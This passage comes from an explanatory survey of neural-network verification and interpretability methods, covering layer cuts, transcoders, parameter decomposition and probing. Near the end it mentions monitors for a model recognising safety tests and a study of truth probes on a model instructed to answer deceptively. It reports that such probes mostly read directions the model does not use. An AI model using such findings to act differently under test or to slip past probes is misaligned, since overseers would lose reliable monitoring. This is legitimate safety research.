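In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe a tool based on the 2019 method that also finds rules with thresholds, such as "unit 5 is above 2,202.6", and passes them to a solver called Marabou. They demonstrate it on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 units.

A rule for the digit 5, with 12 threshold conditions on the 10-unit layer, covered 4,332 training images and 78% of the relevant test images. Marabou proved this rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2, with 15 on/off conditions on the 32-unit layer, covered 917 training images and 18% of the relevant test images. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that the network would not output 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 instead of 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

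The quick proof is less impressive than it looks, because the 10-unit layer has one unit per digit and probably holds the final scores. The rule requires unit 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,779. If these are the scores, the rule itself guarantees that 5 beats eight of its rivals, and the proof only has to check that it also beats 9. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that little of interest can be learned from a property of a layer too close to the output.

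The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. Prophecy takes the training images that satisfy a rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each unit in the layer. Marabou then checks only inputs and layer states within those ranges. The proof therefore does not apply to a new image that satisfies the rule but falls outside them. When a proof fails, the tool narrows the ranges, first to the layer state of a single training image and finally to that image itself. The last check always succeeds because the network's output for that image is already known.

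Prophecy can find rules in much larger networks without proving them. One test used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and 497 pictures of cars and trucks. The 18th layer of CLIP's image encoder produces 263,168 numbers for each picture. A rule with six conditions predicted which pictures CLIP would classify correctly, and it made no mistakes on the training pictures. On held-out pictures, CLIP correctly classified only 67% of those that satisfied the rule. With so many numbers and so few pictures, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit by chance.

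Unproved rules can still be useful. In 2019, the team used patterns from a layer of 4,608 units to speed up a larger MNIST network. Whenever an image fitted a pattern, the program returned the corresponding digit and skipped the remaining layers. The team chose the patterns by their accuracy on validation images. Skipping the layers cut running time by 22%, while accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. That trade may be acceptable for a digit reader, but the patterns don't guarantee the correct digit for a new image.

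### Proving the final part in terms of concepts

A person can't tell from a rule about unit 5 or unit 31 what the network has recognised. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) expresses conditions on the state in ordinary words. It divides an image classifier into an encoder (the prefix), which turns the image into a state, and a head (the suffix), which turns the state into class scores. One of its specifications requires "wheels" to be more strongly present in the state than "ears" whenever the network outputs "truck".

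To measure a concept, they use CLIP's text encoder to turn captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" into vectors and average them. This gives a direction q for each concept. They also fit a map Mz + d that takes the classifier's state to the state CLIP would produce for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between Mz + d and q. When two concepts are compared, the length of Mz + d cancels, so "wheels is stronger than ears" becomes

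(Mz + d) · q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ > (Mz + d) · q_ears/‖q_ears‖,

which is a linear condition on z.

The network's answer and the concept strengths both depend on the image only through z. Mangal and colleagues therefore prove that a specification holds for a set of images exactly when it holds for the states the encoder produces from them. If those states are known, the solver does not have to analyze the encoder.

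They tested this on ResNet18, using a dataset of 26,000 images in ten classes. Its head is a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so each check took at most a few seconds. For each class, they drew a box around the states of the images that the network assigned to it. The solver then searched the box for the state that most violated the specification, and often found violations. Drawing smaller boxes around the states of images that fit the same neuron pattern reduced the violations. Two of the eleven boxes for trucks had none, but only because each contained a single state. The team concludes that the properties hold only in small regions.

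This approach proves nothing about the encoder. The theorem requires the exact set of states that the encoder produces, whereas the experiment uses a box around the states of known images. A new picture of a truck may produce a state outside that box, in which case a proof about the head would not cover that picture. The box also contains combinations of values that no image produces, and some of the violations may occur only at those combinations.

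The specification also runs in the opposite direction from a layer property. "If truck, then wheels over ears" states what must hold when the network answers "truck", not what makes it give that answer. Even a complete proof for the encoder could therefore not be combined with it to guarantee the answer "truck". The team's language can also express conditions that lead to an answer, but none of the reported proofs are for such conditions.

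The meaning of "wheels" is also an empirical matter. The map to CLIP explains about 79% of the variance on test images, and it can go wrong. ResNet18 classified one picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly, but when the team passed ResNet18's state through the map to CLIP's classifier, the output was again "ship".

### Closing the gap at the cut

A box can give a guarantee if its bounds are calculated rather than taken from data. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) divides a network at a chosen layer and calculates lower and upper bounds for each number in the state. The box provably contains every state that the chosen inputs can produce. Only the suffix then needs the more computationally intensive solver.

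However, a box ignores how the numbers vary together. For the inputs considered at the start, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 0, a lies between 1 and 4 and b between 0 and 3. The box therefore includes the state (1, 3), where the toy network ties, so the suffix proof fails even though no input in the region produces that state. The condition "a is at least as large as b" excludes it, but an analyst has to find such a condition first.

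*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* automates part of this search with a method called CoVeNN, which splits a network into several smaller ones to reduce the memory a solver needs. As Duong presents it, CoVeNN proposes assumptions about the numbers passed from each part to the next, tries to verify them, and uses the results to refine them. The final proof requires every assumption to be verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same requirement to larger systems, in which a guarantee about a network holds only if the network's surroundings meet the conditions the guarantee assumes. Approximate checks of each layer cannot replace this verification, since Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, gives a counterexample in which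 such checks do not ensure a reasonable output.

Conditions on hidden layers are also becoming easier to write down. The query language *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lets users name intermediate values in a network and constrain them directly, whereas in 2019 Gopinath and colleagues had to modify their solver to do so.

### The size of the networks

Proofs have reached somewhat larger networks since 2019, though not always by cutting the network at a layer. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, proved patterns for an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units. For the digit 0, they started with a pattern that fixed 751 units and used 751 solver calls to reduce it to 480. Coverage of that digit's test images rose from 72% to 99%, while the usual guarantees, which cover small changes to individual training images, covered no test images. However, the patterns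 span all hidden layers, so they are not conditions at a single cut.

Kolárik and colleagues handled networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units by fixing many units as on or off, according to their state for one input. Their explanations include these on/off conditions, so the explanations remain correct for the original network. They also tried to repeat the two-step scheme at every possible cut by finding a condition for each layer that implies the condition for the next. This worked on medical networks with 13 or 15 inputs, mostly when they fixed units, but timed out on every image benchmark.

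| Network | Size of the part examined | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (Gopinath and colleagues) | 6 layers of 50 units | proof of both parts, for one region |
| Image classifiers (Kolárik and colleagues) | up to 14 layers of 50 units | proof for a region around one image, without a cut |
| MNIST network (Geng and colleagues) | 4 layers of 256 units | proof of patterns across all layers |
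| ResNet18 (Mangal and colleagues) | final layer, 512 numbers to 10 | proof for the head, within boxes drawn from data |
| VGG-19 (Geng and colleagues) | 8,192 units in the fully connected layers | test images only |
| CLIP (*Prophecy*) | 263,168 numbers at one layer | held-out images only |

Geng and colleagues say that verifying their patterns for VGG-19 is currently impossible. None of these proofs is about a language model, whose state at a complete cut grows with every token of text.

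Proved conditions can also be too long to read. Kolárik and colleagues obtain formulas that may take up megabytes, and they rely on other software to turn these into pictures. The pattern for the digit 0 lists 480 units even though it is minimal, and it doesn't show what any of them responds to.

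## The objection that a layer is the wrong boundary

Geng and colleagues proved patterns that span every hidden layer of their network, and some researchers expect good explanations of language models to span every hidden layer too. They object to cutting at a layer because layers are units of the network's design. Nothing in training requires a mechanism to end exactly at a layer boundary.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a four-layer language model (layers 0 to 3) that gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Attention in layer 1 brings information about the opening "<" to the position of "v". This information helps trigger a more specific search in layer 2, which attends to the "<" again and brings over more about it. Feed-forward blocks in layers 2 and 3 then raise the score of ">". When the team removed the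 contribution of layer 2's attention at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer specifically an angled one.

A cut between layers 1 and 2 splits this mechanism, so both accounts would have to describe a half-finished search. The cut also splits everything else the model is computing at that point, and the state mixes intermediate results that may be unrelated.

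The layers also do not correspond neatly to steps. Part of layer 2's attention gets information about the "<" both from layer 0's feed-forward block and directly from the token's initial vector, which is still in the residual stream. In a deeper model, layer 30 can use what layer 5 wrote even if the 24 layers in between do nothing with it.

### Features that write to many layers

Anthropic's answer was to build explanations from units that extend over several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of rewriting a state. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. If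 x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activities of the features there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where the rows of E_ℓ are the directions that the features read, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The estimate of the block's output adds up what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

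Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the squared error of its estimates plus a penalty on active features. If ten consecutive blocks all strengthen the same concept, the transcoder can use one feature for all of them, while ten separate dictionaries would need one each.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced the feed-forward blocks, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team made the test harder by including only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the network on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

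For a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding a constant at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the added constants, which they call error nodes.

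The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the activity of the source. The weight w(s→t) measures how strongly the vectors that s writes reach the direction that t reads. It is summed over all the layers s writes to and all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Suppose s has an activity of 4 and writes to two layers, which contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the weight. The edge is then 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. If the other edges into t add up to 1.5, the value of t before its threshold is 3.5.

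For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letters of those words, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not explain because the attention weights are frozen. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces by 20% the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

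Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what the unexplained part of a block's output affects, but not where it came from. The exact match with the original model is no evidence that the features are right, because error nodes would make even a transcoder with no features match exactly. Better evidence comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally did, with some deviations.

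The transcoder also has routes that the original network lacks. In the original, the feed-forward block in layer 20 computes its output only from the state at layer 20. In the replacement, part of that output can come directly from a feature in layer 5, so a cut at layer 10 is no longer complete. The graph is shorter partly because it skips intermediate steps, some of which the network may actually take.

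### Dividing the weights instead of the states

A transcoder has a different structure from the network it replaces, so it may produce the same outputs by other means. Some researchers avoid this risk by dividing up the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind and noted that standard ways of factorising a weight matrix can't find mechanisms that span layers. The method was hard to scale because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aimed to fix this by using much smaller components and learning which ones each input needs, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

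Bushnaq, who criticised sparse autoencoders in the 2023 discussion, and co-workers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere extended this to a full, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece uvᵀ reads one direction, v, of the incoming vector and writes one direction, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact.

In the toy network, the first layer's matrix, [1, −1; 1, 1], splits into one piece that computes x₁ − x₂ for a and another that computes x₁ + x₂ for b. For the input (0, −2), the second piece gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Weakening or removing this piece doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't need it for that input. For (11, 9), the network needs both pieces.

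In a language model, a separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, as an importance g between 0 and 1. The team then multiplies each piece by a factor m that may lie anywhere between g and 1, and Δ by any factor between 0 and 1. If the estimates are right, none of these changes should affect the output. Five terms in the training loss push towards such a division:

| Term | What it rewards |
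|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | the same output under the most damaging factors that a search can find |
| Random reconstruction | the same output under random factors |
| Importance | few needed pieces at each token |
| Frequency | pieces that are needed rarely, so that one piece does not do several unrelated jobs |
| Remainder | a small Δ |

The adversarial term is new in this version. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. The method must count both as needed because removing either one alone changes the score, even though removing both leaves the output unchanged.

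The model has 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices had 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. An average of 205 were needed at each token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all pieces at full strength and only Δ missing, and 2.94 with only the needed pieces, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

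The division is only partly robust to an adversary. After the adversary had searched for damaging factors for 20 steps, the output's KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the output no longer resembled the original. The team doubts that complete robustness would be desirable, but the explanation depends heavily on how strict the test is. Under a lenient test, which switches off all the other pieces, a graph of only 14 pieces was enough to predict the ">" in the bracket example. The same graph failed completely when an adversary could switch some of the other pieces back on.

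One result favours this approach over transcoders. When the team increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used more features, often by splitting features into narrower ones. This approach also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

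To test their understanding, the team changed the output of a single piece in layer 2 so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, ":o". This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the team had picked an easy case.

This is only weak evidence that mechanisms cross layer boundaries. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and therefore to one layer. A unit spans layers only when the researchers group pieces together, which they seldom did because single pieces were usually interpretable. One such group, for left angled brackets, includes attention pieces from both layer 1 and layer 2. There is stronger evidence that mechanisms span attention heads, which run side by side within a transformer's attention step. Removing one piece in layer 1 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and the interaction it belonged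 to occurred in several heads at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs, like Anthropic's, show how strongly one unit influences another on a given input. Nobody can compute the output from such a graph without the original model.

### Whether some layers are natural boundaries

Even if mechanisms cross layers, most might stay within one stage of the network, so a cut between two stages would divide few of them. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for stages by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swaps did less harm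 than deletions.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of their meaning. From about the midpoint, layers turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the choice. The researchers describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say the stages can overlap.

The swaps reveal boundaries only near the two ends of the network. If layers 12 and 13 can be swapped with little harm, the exact boundary between them can't matter much. The evidence for a change at the midpoint comes from other measurements, such as how closely the logit lens's predictions match the final output. Deleting a layer without harm also doesn't prove that the layer does nothing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) suggests that many components may be able to do the same job, so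 that a later one takes over when an earlier one is missing.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives stronger evidence for a midpoint, based mainly on Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream. Late in the first half, updates tended to point against what was already in the stream, partly erasing it, while in the second half they reinforced it. Skipping a layer in the second half for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the computation for later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

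In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, erasing the information at any one token of the problem affected the answer only when done before about the middle of the network. After that, the vector at the answer position was nearly sufficient on its own, which would make the midpoint a convenient place to cut.

The location of the boundary depends on how it is measured. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied several criteria to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 64-layer base model on school mathematics, updates began to reinforce the residual stream at 73% of the depth, but the logit lens's top five words began to overlap clearly with the final top five only at 94%. By a third criterion, based on the distance between the lens's distribution and the final one, the boundary was at 91% in this model but at 7%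 in one of the smallest. Hu and colleagues call the lens criteria somewhat unstable.

### Harder questions and deeper layers

A fixed boundary would also be less useful if models used more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions with more reasoning steps or in harder mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues also found no sign of it in tests ranging from everyday language understanding to mathematics competitions.

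In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that harder problems take more layers. They used short family stories in which each extra sentence adds one relationship and the answer is a single word, such as "grandson". In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers had fully retrained on the task, especially the larger ones.

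Both this study and the one by Hu and colleagues use versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Curth and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used looser definitions of difficulty and averaged over many answer tokens, which could hide a shift of a few layers. The new evidence has limits too. Curth and colleagues also replaced parts of the state to trace when information reached the final position. It arrived earlier in longer stories about siblings, but this pattern did not hold in stories with more varied relationships.

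How important a layer seems also depends on how performance is measured. A layer that can be removed with little effect on a multiple-choice test may be essential when the model has to write out a solution. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that shallow ones mattered most for retrieval and for the probabilities a model gives to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating answers.

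### The middle band

Other researchers have looked for a stage in the middle of the network, with a boundary at each end. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a probe to recognise the rule from each layer's update using one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to recover. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the attention heads that combined information most strongly, by the team's measure, hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. Such heads were most common in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. The change across layers that marked the middle stage was pronounced only when the team included attention in the measurement,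 and was gradual with the feed-forward blocks alone.

The Jacobian lens, which reads a state by its average effect on later words, also picks out a middle band. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced coherent words from about 38% to about 92% of the depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* locates the start of the band with several statistics. At about 38%, the lens's scores began to concentrate on a few words, the same top word began to persist across neighbouring tokens, and the lens vectors spread out over more dimensions. Near 92%, the lens switched to predicting the next token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that this band is where edits along the lens's directions have a strong effect.

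All these statistics depend on the lens, so a failure of the lens in early layers could look like a boundary in the model. Anthropic's team therefore ran a test without it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries' initial vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

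share = (z_α − z_B) · (z_A − z_B) / ‖z_A − z_B‖².

This value is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near 0 until α passed a threshold, then jumped to near 1. The model had settled on one country by that depth, which is also where the lens became readable.

This is the best evidence for a boundary in any of these studies, because two unrelated measurements agree. But the test used only country names and supports only the start of the band. The team also notes that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

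| What changes | Models | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lens words become coherent, and blended inputs settle | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38% |
| Updates begin to reinforce the residual stream | Llama 3.1 70B | about 50% |
| Updates begin to reinforce the residual stream | Qwen2.5 family | 56% to 75%, with one exception |
| The logit lens shows family words in the story task | five model families | about two-thirds |
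| The logit lens's top five words begin to match the output | Qwen2.5 family | 86% to 97% |
| Jacobian lens switches to the next token | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 92% |

Some of these results seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines predictions, while Anthropic's band of layers with unspoken intermediate concepts extends well into that half. The two studies used different models and different tests, and nobody has run both tests on the same model. Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping a layer changes the size and direction of later updates. The Jacobian lens describes only a small part of the state, so a change in that part could alter the answer while barely affecting their measurement.

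### What the choice of layer changes

Researchers who cut at layers can accept most of this evidence and still hold that a complete cut is valid at any depth, because the state contains everything the suffix receives. If layer 30 uses something that layer 5 wrote, that information must still be in the residual stream at a layer 20 cut. If a mechanism starts before the cut and ends after it, the part before the cut must leave its result in the state. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly argues that a computation with several serial steps needs to store its intermediate results, and that the residual stream is the bottleneck through which they pass from layer to layer.

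This reply is correct for the network itself. As in the toy network, moving the cut only shifts work from one account to the other. An accurate account of P and S remains true even if the layer is poorly chosen, but it may be much longer, because the analyst has to describe half-finished results and everything that merely passes through the layer.

The reply is weaker when a researcher wants to find a particular variable. In the network that compared two pairs of objects, distributed alignment search found both equality variables in the first hidden layer and neither in the third. A researcher who searched only the third layer might wrongly conclude that the network never computed them. Repeating the search at several layers guards against this mistake and shows where a variable first appears and where it stops being useful.

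A change in one statistic is not enough to show that a boundary is real. Exchanging two layers should do little harm if they are on the same side of the boundary and a lot if they are on opposite sides. In the models that Lad and colleagues tested, only the layers at the ends came close to this pattern. The boundary should also stay at the same layer when the task, the wording or the measurement changes.

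A more direct test would be to find, for each layer, the smallest summary of the kind Wentworth asked for. If far fewer variables were enough at one layer than at its neighbours, and this held for many tasks, that layer would be a real boundary in the computation. If the number instead changed smoothly with depth, the choice of layer would be a matter of convenience. The closest existing measurement is by Zhang and colleagues, who found that states at the last token position vary along fewer dimensions in the middle layers. But they didn't measure how much of those states the later layers depend on.

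## Is information found at the cut actually used?

Suppose a prefix passes on both of its inputs unchanged, so that z = (x₁, x₂), and the suffix returns only the first, S(z) = z₁. A probe can recover x₂ from z without error, although x₂ never affects the output. A researcher who reads the state would report that the network has x₂ available, while one who traces effects would report that x₂ plays no part in the network's behaviour. Both statements are true, but the researchers disagree about which one explains the network.

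The suffix can also be sensitive to a direction that carries no information about the input. Suppose the state is (x₁, 0) for every input and the suffix returns z₁ + 5z₂. Adding 1 to the second number raises the output by 5, so steering in this direction has a large effect. But the second number is always 0 on real inputs, so it explains none of the differences between the network's outputs on them. In a large network such a direction would probably vary a little, though perhaps too little to matter.

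A monitor that detects whether a model has recognised a safety test may need only the information in the state, but predicting what the model would do if it hadn't recognised the test requires knowing whether the suffix uses that information. A state can contain information that the suffix doesn't use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers steered one sentence of a prompt and asked the model which one it was. A linear probe could recover the location even when the model's own answer was wrong.

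### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the prefix has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags such as "noun", from its state in ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. The random tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

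| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it memorised meaningless tags nearly as well as it learned real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from their first-layer states.

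*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that random tags can't be in the state. Its probe scored 74% on them, only 20 points below its score on real tags, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The objection seems right, because a state that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag. Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe's accuracy can't establish much, not that the property is absent.

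Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

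### Amnesic probing

A control task never runs the suffix. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did run it, after removing a property from the state. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it reads. For a probe with weights w, this is

z → z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w.

They then train a new probe on the altered states and repeat the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. In the minimal example, the first probe reads z₂, so the removal turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0), and the output stays the same.

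The team applied this to the last layer of BERT, where the suffix is only the step that predicts a word. BERT could see the word it had to predict and got it right 94% of the time. For comparison, the team removed equal numbers of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
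| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions, while removing part-of-speech information harmed them a lot. In a second version, where BERT had to guess hidden words, some of its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, though six is a small sample.

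Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical dependencies, but their evidence is weak. They removed 738 directions from BERT's state, which has 768 numbers at each position, so hardly any of it was left. Removing random directions instead was almost as damaging, and when the words were hidden, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

The result for phrases holds only at that cut. When words were hidden from the model, removing information about phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7 of the 12, so the model may already have used that information by the last layer. Coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only in the later layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read may therefore be a poor place to test whether the model uses it.

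### Features described by their triggers and by their effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The usual kind is based on the texts that activate a feature, and the other is based on the feature's effects on the model's output. To identify these effects, the researchers either applied the logit lens to the feature's direction or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. A language model turned each kind of evidence into a description.

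The researchers tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. For the output test, the studied model generated texts with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Descriptions based on what activates a feature usually did better on the input test, and those based on how it affects the output usually did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Combining both kinds of evidence generally improved both scores.

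The researchers also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, either one description was broader or each covered a different aspect. One feature responded to sentences about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

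The study also found many possible examples of the converse, where a direction affects the output but hardly varies. In some autoencoders for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features never became active on the texts used to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on these features' effects and activated 62% of those in the residual stream. Most needed only a start marker and a single well-chosen token. A direction that seems constant may therefore vary on untested inputs.

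Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature of Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 words that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those words. The output score is how much more likely the highest-ranked of those words becomes when they amplify the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

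Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The units of VGG16 showed a similar split between activity and influence.

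Some of the separation comes from the definitions. An early feature that affects the output through words other than its top 20 gets a low output score, however important it is. The practical advice is better supported. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and scored 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the original benchmark. But their own rerun without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement they report. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it.

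### What a truth probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a single probe reads with what the model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The probe, trained to detect truth, reads a direction w in the model's state after layer 20, at the last token of the prompt. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely each feature's direction dᵢ matches the probe's. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

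Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did. So most of what this probe reads seems to have little effect on the model's answer.

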